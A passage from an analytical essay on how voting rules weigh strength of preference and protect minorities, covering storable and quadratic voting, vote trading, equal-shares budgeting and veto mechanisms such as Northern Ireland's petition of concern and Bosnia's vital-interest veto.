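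A group could instead set a different threshold for each statement. Under Dietrich and List's conditions, only one set of thresholds in the contract case always gives a consistent answer to every question. All nine judges must agree before the court can accept that a contract forbade the sale, that the supplier made the sale or that she is liable, while a single vote is enough to reject any of these. In the weapons example, no set of thresholds works.

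A real court cannot leave a case undecided. If it finds for the supplier whenever it fails to reach a view, a threshold of seven out of nine favours suppliers over the people who sue them, just as a supermajority rule favours the status quo.

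## Letting strength of feeling count, from Dahl to quadratic voting

Few people think a judge's vote should count for more because she feels strongly about the verdict, but the question is harder when citizens vote on their own interests. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the American political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether a majority that barely cares should be able to overrule a minority that cares a great deal. Suppose 51 people would each gain 1 from a measure and 49 people would each lose 10. It passes by 51 votes to 49, although the gains total 51 and the losses total 490.

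*The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) quotes Dahl's view that probably nobody would defend majority rule in every such case. But he found no workable remedy, partly because nobody can observe how strongly other people feel. According to the reading notes on adambrown.info, he also considered judicial review and the equal representation of states in the US Senate, and decided that neither solved the problem. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they care about the question.

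The sums in the example assume that we can compare one person's loss with another's gain. Polls ask people how strongly they agree or disagree, but Kendall and Carey doubted that the answers measure intensity in a politically useful way. They also denied that a preference should prevail just because it is strong. Dahl's answer to the problem of measurement was that "we must guess intelligently about such things". Casella and Sanchez endorse this answer in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (2020).

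### When the majority should win, and who loses most

Majority voting and adding up benefits give different answers only when the minority's stronger feelings outweigh its smaller numbers. In a 51 to 49 vote, the minority has to care about 4% more than the majority on average, and in a 70 to 30 vote, more than 2.3 times as much.

Over many votes, people's gains and losses may roughly even out, but not for a persistent minority. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) gives the example of 100 citizens voting on three issues, where the same 55 oppose the same 45 each time.

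| Issue | Worth to each of the 55 | Worth to each of the 45 | Total for the 55 | Total for the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 |

Under simple majority the 55 win all three votes, and they would win every vote even if there were a million issues. Letting the 45 win the third vote would raise the total benefit from 330 to 410. A two-thirds threshold would not achieve this, because neither group could pass anything. Mill's proportional representation would not achieve it either, because the 55 would still outvote the 45 in the assembly.

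### Turnout as a sign of strong feeling

Voting takes time and effort, so people who care little may stay at home. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) shows that this can solve Dahl's problem without changing the ballot. In its model, a person votes if the burden of voting is less than the value of winning multiplied by the chance that one vote will decide the result. Someone who cares ten times as much will therefore accept ten times the burden.

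Suppose 90,000 people would gain 1 each from a measure and 10,000 would lose 10 each, so total losses are 100,000 and total gains are 90,000. If 1% of the supporters vote, about 10% of the opponents will, because each has ten times as much at stake, and the measure fails by roughly 1,000 votes to 900. A vote for the trailing side is slightly more likely to be decisive, which narrows the gap, but Krishna and Morgan prove that this does not reverse the result. As the electorate grows, the side with more at stake in total becomes almost certain to win.

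A two-thirds threshold upsets this balance. Supporters of a change need twice as many votes as their opponents. When the result is close, an opponent's vote is also about twice as likely to be decisive, so more opponents vote. The change therefore passes only if its supporters' total benefit is more than four times its opponents' total loss. In Rae's calculation, which assumes everybody votes, a two-thirds rule suited people who thought an unwanted change was only twice as bad as an unwanted rejection.

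The argument assumes that the burden of voting is unrelated to people's opinions. If one side's supporters face longer queues or cannot take time off work, their low turnout may look like indifference. The model also predicts that turnout will fall towards zero as the electorate grows. Turnout in national elections is far higher, which means many people must vote out of duty or habit, and their votes reveal much less about how strongly they feel. In the published version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan (2015) add that the wrong side can win when the size of the electorate and the burden of voting do not meet certain conditions.

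Politicians also respond to strong feelings. Hill (2022), in *Frustrated Majorities*, argues that American candidates often side with a committed minority because it improves their chances of winning. That may help a minority whose votes a candidate needs, but does little for one that every candidate can safely ignore.

### Trading votes

Members of a legislature can show what matters to them by exchanging votes. In a council of three towns with one vote each, for example, every town might want its own bridge. Each bridge would be worth 10 to its town, after that town's share of the cost, and would cost each of the other two towns 3. Without a trade, each bridge loses by two votes to one. If the first town votes for the second's bridge, the second for the third's and the third for the first's, all three bridges pass, and every town gains 10 − 3 − 3 = 4.

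Two of the towns could do better by leaving out the third. If they vote only for their own two bridges, each gains 7 and the third town loses 6. So even when a trade could help everyone, some members may have a reason to make a different trade that hurts those left out.

Riker and Brams showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that a series of trades can leave everybody worse off, including the traders. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reproduces their example of three legislators and six bills. Without trading, all six bills pass, and each legislator gains 2 overall. The second legislator gains 2 from bill X and loses 4 from bill Y, while the third loses 4 from X and gains 2 from Y, so they agree to defeat both bills. This helps them, but the first legislator misses out on a gain of 3 from each bill. After two similar trades, all three legislators are worse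 off than if nobody had traded.

| After each trade | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both partners gain from every trade, but by the end all six bills have failed and everyone has lost 2. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably beneficial but constant trading may not be. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in another article called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the same thing can happen when decisions must be unanimous, so a higher threshold does not solve the problem.

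Trading votes doesn't help the persistent minority of 45, because the other 55 citizens already win every vote and have no reason to give one up. Trades are also hard to arrange in a referendum, as Buchanan and Tullock explain in *Simple Majority Voting*, because a secret ballot prevents people from checking whether others kept their promises. Selling votes has the further problem that a vote is worth something to a buyer only if it might change the result, which depends on who holds all the other votes. Casella and Macé conclude that trading and selling votes are usually inefficient, and that letting people move their own votes from one question to another is more promising.

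### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, a system that lets strength of feeling count. Each person has one regular vote on every proposal and a small stock of bonus votes to add wherever they like. The side with more votes wins. Cumulative voting, which Illinois used to elect its lower house until 1980, is similar but lets people concentrate their votes on a candidate.

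One bonus vote each would be enough to help the minority of 45. If they all use it on the third issue, they have 90 votes there. If the other 55 voters use theirs on the first issue, which matters most to them, they have only 55 votes on the third and lose it. The majority could move its bonus votes, but it would need 36 of them to beat 90 votes on any one issue, so its 55 bonus votes can protect only one.

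*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested the idea in 13 laboratory sessions with 182 students. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in succession, and each student had as many bonus votes as there were proposals. Before each vote, a computer gave every student a random number between −100 and 100, which determined whether they were for or against the proposal and how much they would earn if their side won. Students had to decide whether to save their bonus votes without knowing what later proposals would be worth to them.

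The researchers measured the possible gain from voting as the difference between settling disagreements at random and always choosing the side with more at stake. Groups of two achieved 38 percentage points more of this gain with storable votes than with one vote per proposal, and groups of six achieved 4 points more, but groups of three achieved 3 points less. Pairs benefited most because a disagreement between two people with one vote each is always a tie. In a group of three, one person who has saved several votes can defeat the other two on the last proposal without caring more about it.

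Few students followed the theoretically best strategy, which requires difficult calculations. But most cast more votes when they had more at stake, and that was enough to bring the groups' results close to the predictions.

In the experiment on persistent minorities, the two sides disagreed about both proposals in every round, and each student had two bonus votes. Under simple majority voting, the minority would never have won.

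| Majority and minority | Strength of feeling | Votes the minority won | Minority member's earnings, as a share of a majority member's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | Varies within each side | About 15% | 16–20% |
| 5 and 4 | Varies within each side | About 23% | 30% |
| 3 and 2 | Same for everyone on a side | 20–25% | 33–45% |

Minorities did better when their members all cared about the same proposal, because they then spent their bonus votes together. In those sessions, groups achieved 2 points more of the possible gain than they would have under simple majority. When feelings varied within each side, they achieved almost 10 points less, so protecting the minority left the group as a whole somewhat worse off.

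Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, used survey responses collected during student elections at Columbia University to estimate the effect of giving each voter one bonus vote. In their estimates, a minority with particularly strong feelings had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest, and 85–95% of those wins raised the total benefit to voters.

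### Why the price of votes should be quadratic

Under quadratic voting, people buy votes, and *v* votes cost *v*². One vote therefore costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Suppose a win is worth *u* to a voter and each vote she buys raises her side's chance of winning by *p*. Buying *v* votes gives her an expected benefit of *puv*, so she chooses *v* to make

*puv* − *v*²

as large as possible. An extra fraction of a vote is worth *pu* per unit and costs 2*v* per unit. She should keep buying until the two are equal, at

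*v* = *pu*/2.

If *p* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. In Dahl's problem, each of the 49 opponents buys ten times as many votes as each of the 51 supporters, so the opponents win by 490 to 51.

Other pricing rules do not have this effect. If every vote cost 1, anyone with *pu* above 1 would buy as many as they could afford, and anyone with *pu* below 1 would buy none. If *v* votes cost *v*³, someone who cared 100 times as much would buy only 10 times as many votes.

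In reality, *p* is not exactly the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, prove that the method still works in a large electorate under these conditions:

- Each voter's value is an independent draw from the same distribution, which everyone knows and which has upper and lower limits.
- Voters know only their own values, act alone and buy the number of votes that serves them best.
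- The benefit of winning changes smoothly when the vote is very close, instead of jumping at a tie.
- Money is worth the same to everyone.

As the number of voters grows, the expected loss from wrong decisions approaches zero. The most surprising part of the proof concerns elections that one side is very likely to win, where someone on the losing side with an extreme opinion may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to reverse the result alone. But with ten times as many voters, the chance that such a person exists falls to about a tenth, so the expected loss still approaches zero.

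To avoid charging money, organisers can give everyone the same number of credits to spend across several questions. A voter with 100 credits who values winning two questions at 8 and 6 should cast 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, which uses all the credits (8² + 6² = 100). A voter who values them at 4 and 3 should cast the same votes, so the votes show which questions matter most to each person but not who cares more overall.

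### Trials of quadratic voting

In 2019, Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank bills that were competing for limited funds. Each member had 100 tokens to spend. The exercise showed that legislators could use the method, but because they all belonged to one party and were setting priorities, it is weak evidence of how rival parties would use it to pass laws.

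Casella and Sanchez tested simplified versions of storable and quadratic voting in May 2016, in an online survey of 647 Californians about four real ballot proposals on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. People voted on each proposal, then divided 100 points among the four to show how important each was. Half the sample also received one bonus vote. The other half could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, so concentrating their votes reduced their total weight.

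All four results were the same as under simple majority. To see how often they might differ, the researchers drew 10,000 simulated electorates at random from the respondents and applied several assumptions about how people would use their votes. The table gives the averages for the combined sample.

| System | Share of possible gain captured | Simulations in which a minority won at least once |
|---|---|---|
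| Simple majority | 89% | None |
| Storable votes | 94% | 18% |
| Quadratic voting | 97% | 34% |

The differences in the share captured were not statistically significant. In simulations where a minority won, total benefit fell about one time in seven. With the choices people actually made in the two separate samples, it fell in 28% of minority wins under storable votes and 36% under quadratic voting. Both systems let minorities with strong feelings win sometimes, but the evidence that they improve decisions overall is modest.

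### Collusion, wealth, false identities and mistakes

The proof for quadratic voting assumes that people act alone. If ten voters with the same interest agree to count one another's gains as their own, each will buy ten times as many votes, and together they will have as much influence as 100 people acting separately. Using credits instead of money does not prevent this. Two voters with 100 credits each, who care about different questions, can each cast 10 votes on their own question. If both instead spend 50 credits on each question, together they cast about 14 votes on each.

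A secret ballot is the main obstacle to such agreements, as it is to vote trading, because each member of the group would do better to break the agreement and could do so without being found out. It works best against large groups of strangers. Families, close friends and disciplined parties may keep their promises anyway.

Voters can also cheat by using false identities. If votes cost money, a voter pays 100 for ten votes under one name, but only 10 for one vote under each of ten names. If the organisers hand out credits instead, each false identity gets a new set of credits, much as a false registration gets a new vote in an ordinary election. A credit system therefore needs reliable identity checks, as any election does.

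Charging money also favours the rich. If a pound matters a tenth as much to one person as to another, the first will buy ten times as many votes when both care equally about the result. The rising price limits this advantage, since 100 times the money buys only ten times the votes, but does not remove it. Giving everyone the same number of credits to spend on votes does remove it, but ignores differences in how much people care overall.

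Voters may also find the system hard to use. In the California survey, 40% of respondents given the simplified quadratic ballot chose the single heaviest vote, although in theory only 24% should have. Casella and Sanchez found that quadratic voting performed better when they added one ordinary vote on each proposal. These added votes reduce the damage from such mistakes but also make the system more like storable votes.

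### Equal shares of a budget

Some cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget. The standard method funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, so a united majority can decide how all of it is spent. The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can be spent only on projects that voter supports. It repeatedly funds the project that costs its supporters the least relative to the support they gave it, and splits the cost among them as evenly as their remaining money allows.

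Suppose 100 residents have £10,000 to spend, or £100 each. The 60 who live in the north support three projects, and the 40 in the south support two others.

| Project | Supporters | Cost | Cost per supporter | Standard method | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern playground | 60 | £3,000 | £50 | Wins | Wins |
| Northern trees | 60 | £3,000 | £50 | Wins | Wins |
| Northern sports court | 60 | £4,000 | £67 | Wins | Loses |
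| Southern benches | 40 | £2,000 | £50 | Loses | Wins |
| Southern garden | 40 | £2,000 | £50 | Loses | Wins |

The standard method gives the north everything. Under equal shares, each resident pays for two projects, which leaves the northerners no money for the sports court.

*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) describes a 2023 vote in the Swiss city of Aarau that combined equal shares with a cumulative ballot. The 1,703 people who voted chose among 33 projects for a budget of 50,000 Swiss francs. Each had 10 points to distribute among at least three projects, so someone with a strong favourite could give it 8 points and two others 1 each, though few did. The city let immigrants and people as young as 15 take part, and checked identities using social security numbers.

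Pournaras reports that popular but expensive projects tend to win under the standard method, while equal shares tends to replace them with several cheaper ones that together satisfy more people. More projects win, they are spread more evenly across the city, and welfare, education and culture projects do better. In surveys, voters preferred the new methods and thought them fairer, even when their own projects lost.

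The comparison is weakened by the fact that Aarau's results for the standard method are hypothetical. Residents knew the actual rules when they proposed their projects, and under the standard method they might have proposed larger ones or voted differently. Only 808 people answered the survey after the vote, and they may have been unusually interested in the process. Equal shares also needs a budget to divide. It could pay for soundproofing for the residents who dread noise from the local bar, but it could not decide when the bar should close.

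## Flags that suspend or toughen a majority vote, 1970 to 2026

A flagging rule keeps simple majority voting in place until enough members object, whereas storable and quadratic votes change everyone's ballot on every question.

How much a flag rule differs from a fixed supermajority depends on how often opponents flag. Suppose an assembly has 90 members, any 30 of them can flag a proposal, and a flagged proposal needs two thirds of the votes. If everyone votes, 31 opponents can defeat any proposal by flagging it. If opponents flag everything they dislike, the assembly in effect needs two thirds for all its business. The flag rule is milder only if some opponents hold back because they care too little, cannot find partners or would have to justify themselves.

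| Scheme | Who may flag | How many | What follows | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium's alarm bell (1970) | Members of one language group in parliament | Three quarters of the group | The government has 30 days to respond, then parliament votes as usual | Twice by 2017 |
| Northern Ireland's petition of concern (1998) | Members of the Assembly | 30, since 2022 from more than one party | A 14-day wait, then a vote that needs support from both communities | 118 times in 2011–16 alone |
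| The EU's yellow card (2009) | National parliaments | A third of their votes, or a quarter on policing and criminal justice | The European Commission must review its proposal, but may keep it | Three times from 2012 to 2016 |
| The Stormont brake (2023) | Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly | 30, from at least two parties | The UK government decides whether the request meets the legal tests for suspending a new EU rule | Requests refused in 2025 and 2026 |

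### Flags that only delay

Belgium's alarm bell protects French speakers, who are a minority in the national parliament, though Dutch speakers can use it too. In a language group of 60 members, 45 must sign a statement that a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities. The bill then goes to the cabinet, which, apart from the prime minister, has equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers. After the cabinet responds, a simple majority can still pass the bill, and the same group cannot use the alarm bell against it again.

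French speakers used the alarm bell procedure in 2010 against a bill to split the bilingual electoral district around Brussels. The government had already resigned, and parliament dissolved about a week later, so the cabinet never settled the dispute. The parties agreed to split the district in 2012 as part of a wider bargain. The procedure is rarely used, and it is hard to tell why. Ministers may settle disputes early because they know it could be used, or a coalition that needs both language groups may have to settle them anyway.

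The yellow card lets national parliaments object that the EU is trying to do something its member states could do as well themselves. Parliaments have eight weeks to send their reasons. Each country has two votes, so the 27 members have 54 in total, and a yellow card requires a third of them, or 18. In 2012 parliaments cast 19 votes against a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, saying it lacked political support, but denied that the parliaments' objection was correct.

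The Commission kept the other two proposals that received yellow cards. One was for a European public prosecutor, which a smaller group of countries went ahead with in 2017. The other tightened the rules on workers sent temporarily to another country. Ten of the eleven countries whose parliaments objected to it were in central and eastern Europe, which sends many such workers, but the EU adopted a version of it in 2018. The yellow card had let a concentrated minority show that it cared, but it did not stop the majority from going ahead. It is a particularly weak flag because the body that wrote the proposal also reviews it.

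### The petition of concern

Northern Ireland is divided between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want to join the Republic of Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set up a power-sharing government after thirty years of conflict in which more than 3,500 people died. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Under the original version of the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, any 30 members could make a vote require cross-community support by signing a petition of concern.

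A proposal can win that support in two ways. Under parallel consent, it needs a majority of all members voting, of nationalists voting and of unionists voting. Under the weighted majority, it needs 60% of all members voting and at least 40% of the nationalists and 40% of the unionists voting. The weighted majority is easier to reach for a proposal that divides one community but has broad support elsewhere.

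The Northern Ireland Assembly's vote on 12 January 2026 shows how the tests work. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, had proposed that Northern Ireland seek observer status in the European Parliament. The Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026) record 50 votes for the motion and 33 against. All 34 nationalists and all 16 others supported it, and all 33 unionists opposed it.

| Group | Votes in favour | Needed for parallel consent | Needed for the weighted majority |
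|---|---|---|---|
| All 83 members voting | 50 | 42 | 50 |
| 34 nationalists | 34 | 18 | 14 |
| 33 unionists | 0 | 17 | 14 |

The motion failed both tests because it had no unionist support. It had enough votes to pass by simple majority, and exactly enough to pass under a plain 60% rule. If 14 unionists had changed sides, the motion would have passed by 64 to 19. The votes of the 16 members registered as "other" count towards the overall total but cannot make up for missing support in either community.

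Flagging one proposal does not change the voting rule for similar ones. On 8 December 2025, the day the petition was presented, members of the Northern Ireland Assembly also voted on an amendment calling for a European Commission office in Belfast (*Minutes of Proceedings*, 2025). Nobody had petitioned against the amendment, so it passed on a simple majority, by 42 to 33, although it fell with the rest of the motion in January. On the day the motion fell, the Assembly approved a separate motion for an EU office in Belfast by 47 to 29, again without a petition.

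### From seven petitions to 118

The Agreement, as quoted by the Belfast human rights organisation CAJ (2018), had described a petition as a way to start a review. After a petition, members were to vote on whether the measure could go ahead without a special procedure. If that vote lacked cross-community support, the procedure was compulsory, and a committee would examine whether the measure met equality and human rights requirements. The Act required only that the Assembly's rules allow a referral to the committee, so a petition raised the threshold without anyone having to check whether the objection was sound.

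McCulloch (2017), in *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*, counts seven petitions of concern between 1998 and 2003, 33 in the 2007–2011 term and 118 in the 2011–2016 term. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* gives a slightly lower figure for the last term. These counts exaggerate the number of disputes, because each amendment to a bill can have its own petition. The 118 petitions concerned 33 topics. Members of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), then the largest unionist party, tabled 46 of the petitions against amendments to one welfare benefits bill.

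The DUP could petition alone because it had 38 of the 108 seats. By The Detail's count, its members signed 86 petitions, 82 of them without help from another party. Sinn Féin members signed 29, as did members of the SDLP, a smaller nationalist party. In November 2015 the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 in favour of same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked the motion. Parties also used petitions to protect their own members. Three of the five members found guilty of misconduct since September 2012 escaped any sanction this way.

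McCulloch classed about 70% of the petition topics from 2011 to 2016 as matters that other divided countries commonly treat as a community's vital interests, such as language, education, symbols and power-sharing. Another 12% concerned equality for other groups, including same-sex couples, and 18% looked partisan. She also thinks critics have exaggerated the resulting deadlock, and cites research showing that the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto, passed only eight more laws over the same period. That comparison is weak evidence, since a count of laws doesn't show which bills ministers never introduced because they expected a petition, or which passed only after losing important clauses.

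A Northern Ireland Assembly committee considered replacing community designations and petitions with a 65% weighted majority, but its members could not agree, according to the Assembly. A 65% rule would have treated "other" members the same as unionists and nationalists, and would also have defeated the motion of January 2026. But it would protect unionists or nationalists only while that group could cast more than 35% of the votes.

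In 2015 the DUP and Sinn Féin made a voluntary promise to use petitions only in "exceptional circumstances" and to explain what harm they feared. Ten months later, The Detail reported that the parties had not sent the Speaker the new guidelines they had promised to send within a month.

### The reform of 2022

The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* turned the petition into a slower procedure with several new limits:

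- The 30 signatories must include members of at least two parties, or an independent member and someone else from outside that member's ranks, such as a party member or another independent.
- The vote waits for a consideration period of 14 days, and 30 members must then confirm the petition.
- Nobody can petition against a sanction for misconduct or against the first vote on a bill's general principles.
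- The Speaker and deputy speakers cannot sign.

A petition still needed 30 signatures, but the Assembly had shrunk from 108 members to 90, so 30 signatures represented a third of the members instead of 28%. This change mattered more in practice than the two-party rule, because the DUP no longer had 30 members. The two-party rule would matter again if one party won 30 seats. Of the 31 signatures on the petition of December 2025, 25 came from the DUP, five from the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) and one from the smaller Traditional Unionist Voice (TUV). The UUP explained in *Petition of Concern on Observer Status in the European Parliament* that its members had signed to make sure the petition reached the threshold.

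The parties had also agreed in 2020 that petitions should not apply to motions without legal or procedural effect, but this needed new standing orders, the Assembly's rules of procedure. In the SDLP's *O’Toole* (2026), Matthew O'Toole, the Assembly's opposition leader, complained that these still did not exist nearly four years after the Act. Members could therefore petition against the non-binding motion on observer status. The Alliance Party's *Reform of Petition of Concern essential after latest abuse, says Tennyson* (2025) calls the petition a "sectarian veto". The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Brexit and Beyond* reports that Emma Little-Pengelly, the DUP deputy First Minister, replied that a petition was the way to show that a proposal lacked community consensus.

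agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* describes the January vote as the first successful use of a petition since the one against same-sex marriage in 2015. The long gap is poor evidence that the reform worked, because political disputes kept the Assembly from functioning for nearly five of those years.

### Petitions and a failed brake request in 2026

In June 2026 the DUP petitioned against a proposal to raise the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, with exceptions for the most serious offences. NI4Kids' *Stormont Petition of Concern Delays Vote on Raising Age of Criminal Responsibility* reports that the TUV and four UUP members supported the petition. If the DUP supplied 25 signatures, as it had in December, the petition had exactly the 30 it needed, and any one of the four UUP members could have stopped it by refusing to sign. Slugger O'Toole's *One Bill, Three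 Stories, Zero Changes* (2026) notes that the other four UUP members did not sign. Doug Beattie, who had resigned from the party, wanted to raise the age to 12.

The petition delayed the vote until after 29 June, according to the Irish Examiner's *Delay to vote on age of criminal responsibility after Northern Ireland incidents*. The SDLP said most of the Assembly clearly supported the change. It is hard to describe the proposal as a threat to the unionist community, because the dispute was about how to treat children who commit crimes and unionists disagreed among themselves.

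In November the DUP petitioned against a Sinn Féin bill that would have required the Department of Education to plan for enough teachers and other staff in Irish-language schools. The UUP signed too. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reports that the DUP's leader connected the petition with Sinn Féin's "arrogance" in a separate dispute over a parade at Drumcree. Pat Sheehan, who had introduced the bill, called the petition a disgraceful abuse of a procedure meant for minorities. The UUP's leader, Jon Burrows, said he opposed the bill because it duplicated existing work and cost too much. A unionist could hold these ordinary policy objections without thinking that the bill harmed unionists as a group.

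The DUP also tried to use the Stormont brake that month. Some EU rules on goods still apply in Northern Ireland after Brexit, and the brake allows the UK government to suspend a new version of such a rule at the request of 30 Assembly members. The new version must differ significantly from the old one and have a significant, lasting effect on everyday life in Northern Ireland in particular. In January 2025, the government had refused an earlier request about chemical labelling. It refused the new request because the legal threshold had not been met, according to 4ni's *Alliance Criticises Failed DUP Stormont Brake Bid* (2026). The brake needs the same number of signatures as the petition but, unlike the petition, also requires somebody other than the objectors to accept their reasons.

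### What Schwartz and Farry concluded

Alex Schwartz, a legal scholar at the University of Glasgow, and Stephen Farry, a professor at Ulster University and former Alliance politician, assessed the reform at a seminar in Belfast in December 2026. Both thought the community veto problem had eased but not gone away, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021) records that Farry, then an MP, supported reform but asked witnesses whether a wait of up to 16 days between a petition and a vote would be too cumbersome.

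Schwartz measured how cross-community voting changes each party's power. His method calculates how often a party's vote would decide the result if every combination of the other parties' votes were equally likely. Suppose an assembly has one unionist party with 35 seats, one nationalist party with 35 and one "other" party with 20. Under simple majority, any two parties can pass a proposal, so each party is decisive whenever the remaining two disagree, which is half the time. Under cross-community rules, a proposal passes if and only if the unionist and nationalist parties both support it. Those two parties are still each decisive half the time, but the "other" party never is.

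The actual Assembly has more parties, so the effect is less extreme. Schwartz estimated that cross-community voting reduces this absolute power by about 41 percentage points for Alliance, which registers as "other". Alliance's share of all the parties' power falls by about 24 points. The rules have always reduced Alliance's power, but they reduce it more now that it is the third-largest party. Sinn Féin and the smaller parties also lose absolute power, and only the DUP gains. Schwartz said the unfairness had become worse.

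The calculation is good evidence about the voting rules but not about everyday influence. It assumes that parties vote as blocs and that Sinn Féin is as likely to side with the DUP as with Alliance. It also applies to votes that already require cross-community support, so a reform that makes petitions rarer could help Alliance without improving these figures. Schwartz thought the two-party requirement would let more policies pass, because one party can no longer trigger the veto alone.

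### Delaying flags and vetoes compared

A delay helps when the majority has made a mistake or can easily change its plan to suit the objectors. The Athenians needed only a second meeting to withdraw the order to massacre the men of Mytilene. But delay offers little protection against a majority that knows what it is doing and is prepared to wait. If 60 members want to close a minority's schools, a two-week pause only postpones the closure.

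A veto protects the schools. McCulloch quotes the political scientist Arend Lijphart, who argued that groups with vetoes would seldom need to use them, because having a veto makes a group feel safe and each group knows that others could retaliate. She also cites research suggesting that groups may refuse to join a peace agreement without a veto. Northern Ireland's record gives Lijphart's prediction some support before 2011, but much less afterwards. During the welfare dispute, the DUP blocked amendments to the final bill, and Sinn Féin and the SDLP then joined the Greens in blocking the bill itself, so the threat of retaliation did not keep the parties from using their vetoes.

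Northern Ireland's petition of concern combines a delay with a veto for each community, much like the veto Calhoun wanted for each major interest. It can be more selective than Calhoun's concurrent majority because it takes effect only when Assembly members request it. The 2022 Act gives the parties 14 days to reach a compromise, but a party that prefers the status quo can wait out the 14 days and then confirm its petition.

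### Whether flagging should cost something

Suppose a bill would benefit the majority by a total of 60. A veto does more good than harm if the bill would harm the minority by 100, but not if it would harm them by only 10. If the minority gives up nothing to raise a flag, it has a reason to block the bill in both cases. If it had to give up something worth 60, it would block the bill only in the first case. Nobody can set the required sacrifice this accurately, but a smaller one would at least discourage flags over trifles.

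Athens fined prosecutors who attacked a proposal and won little support from the jury. Legislatures could ration flags instead. In 2021 Professor Tonge, a witness before the committee examining the reform, suggested limiting the number of petitions each party could table, according to Parallel Parliament. A party would have to save its petitions for the issues that mattered most to it, much as voters save bonus votes under Casella's system. If a party had ten petitions for a whole term, the DUP could not have tabled 46 against amendments to one bill. But its opponents could also have exhausted its allowance by proposing eleven harmful amendments. Counting petitions by bill would avoid that problem.

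Having to find a partner also makes flagging harder. This is probably the strongest check in the present rules, since the UUP can refuse to sign, as four of its members did in June. But it hardly restrains two parties that agree on most things, and it penalises small or isolated groups. A minority with 20 seats and no allies cannot flag anything, however much it cares.

### Who decides what is vital

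Northern Ireland lets objectors decide whether an interest is vital. North Macedonia instead lists the subjects on which minorities have a veto, including language, education, culture, symbols and local government. A list prevents a party from vetoing a welfare bill or an inquiry into its own members, but it can leave out subjects that turn out to matter. McCulloch's example is a road that would connect the mainly nationalist city of Derry (Londonderry) more closely with Dublin. Under a list, the road would normally count as infrastructure, although many people saw it as a question about the two communities.

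The list may also include too much. A bill about staffing in Irish-language schools concerns language and education, so unionists could veto it under almost any list, whether or not it harmed them. To deal with this, Schwartz proposed that certain subjects, such as flags, emblems, language and national identity, be presumed suitable for a petition, but that opponents of the petition could rebut the presumption by showing that the measure would do no appreciable harm to another community. He thought the Irish-language bill might not qualify for a petition under such a test. He suggested a panel that could judge the evidence quickly.

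McCulloch prefers to allow a veto on any subject while requiring objectors to explain the harm in writing and setting a threshold high enough that parties must cooperate to reach it. Questions that nobody foresaw can then still be vetoed. But a written explanation restrains nobody unless someone can reject a bad one, and she does not say who that should be.

Northern Ireland's local councils already have an outside lawyer assess some objections to majority decisions. Hughes (2018), in *Stormont's petition of concern*, considered whether the councils' "call-in" procedure could replace petitions at Stormont. Fifteen per cent of a council's members can ask it to reconsider a decision. If they say that the decision would unfairly harm part of the community, the council must obtain a lawyer's opinion on whether the objection has merit. If the lawyer finds that it does, the decision needs 80% of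 the votes. In a council of 40, six members can force a reconsideration, but they can't raise the threshold to 32 votes without the lawyer's agreement.

### Bosnia's vital-interest veto

Bosnia and Herzegovina has combined a veto with outside review since the peace agreement of 1995. Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs have five delegates each in the upper house of its parliament. Three delegates from one group can declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of their people. If another group disputes this, a committee with one delegate from each people has five days to find a compromise. If it fails, the case goes to the Constitutional Court. As in Northern Ireland, delegates can object to a proposal on any subject, but Schwartz noted that they must prove that the measure would impair the interest.

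McCulloch counts nine cases that reached the court between 1996 and 2013. The court found a threat to Bosniak interests in three, including cases on refugees and residence, and a threat to Croat interests in one, on higher education. Objectors therefore lost most of their cases. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, a petition needs no proof of such a threat.

Bosnia also has a veto that requires no such proof. Two thirds of the members from either of the country's two regions, called entities, can block a decision. The lower house has 42 members, 14 of them from the mainly Serb region, so ten members can stop a law. McCulloch reports that politicians use the vital-interest veto more sparingly than this one, and suggests that this may be partly because they have to justify it. The comparison is useful because both vetoes are used in the same country and by many of the same politicians. But Serb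 politicians who can block a law with ten votes have little need to go to court, so they may be using the easier veto instead.

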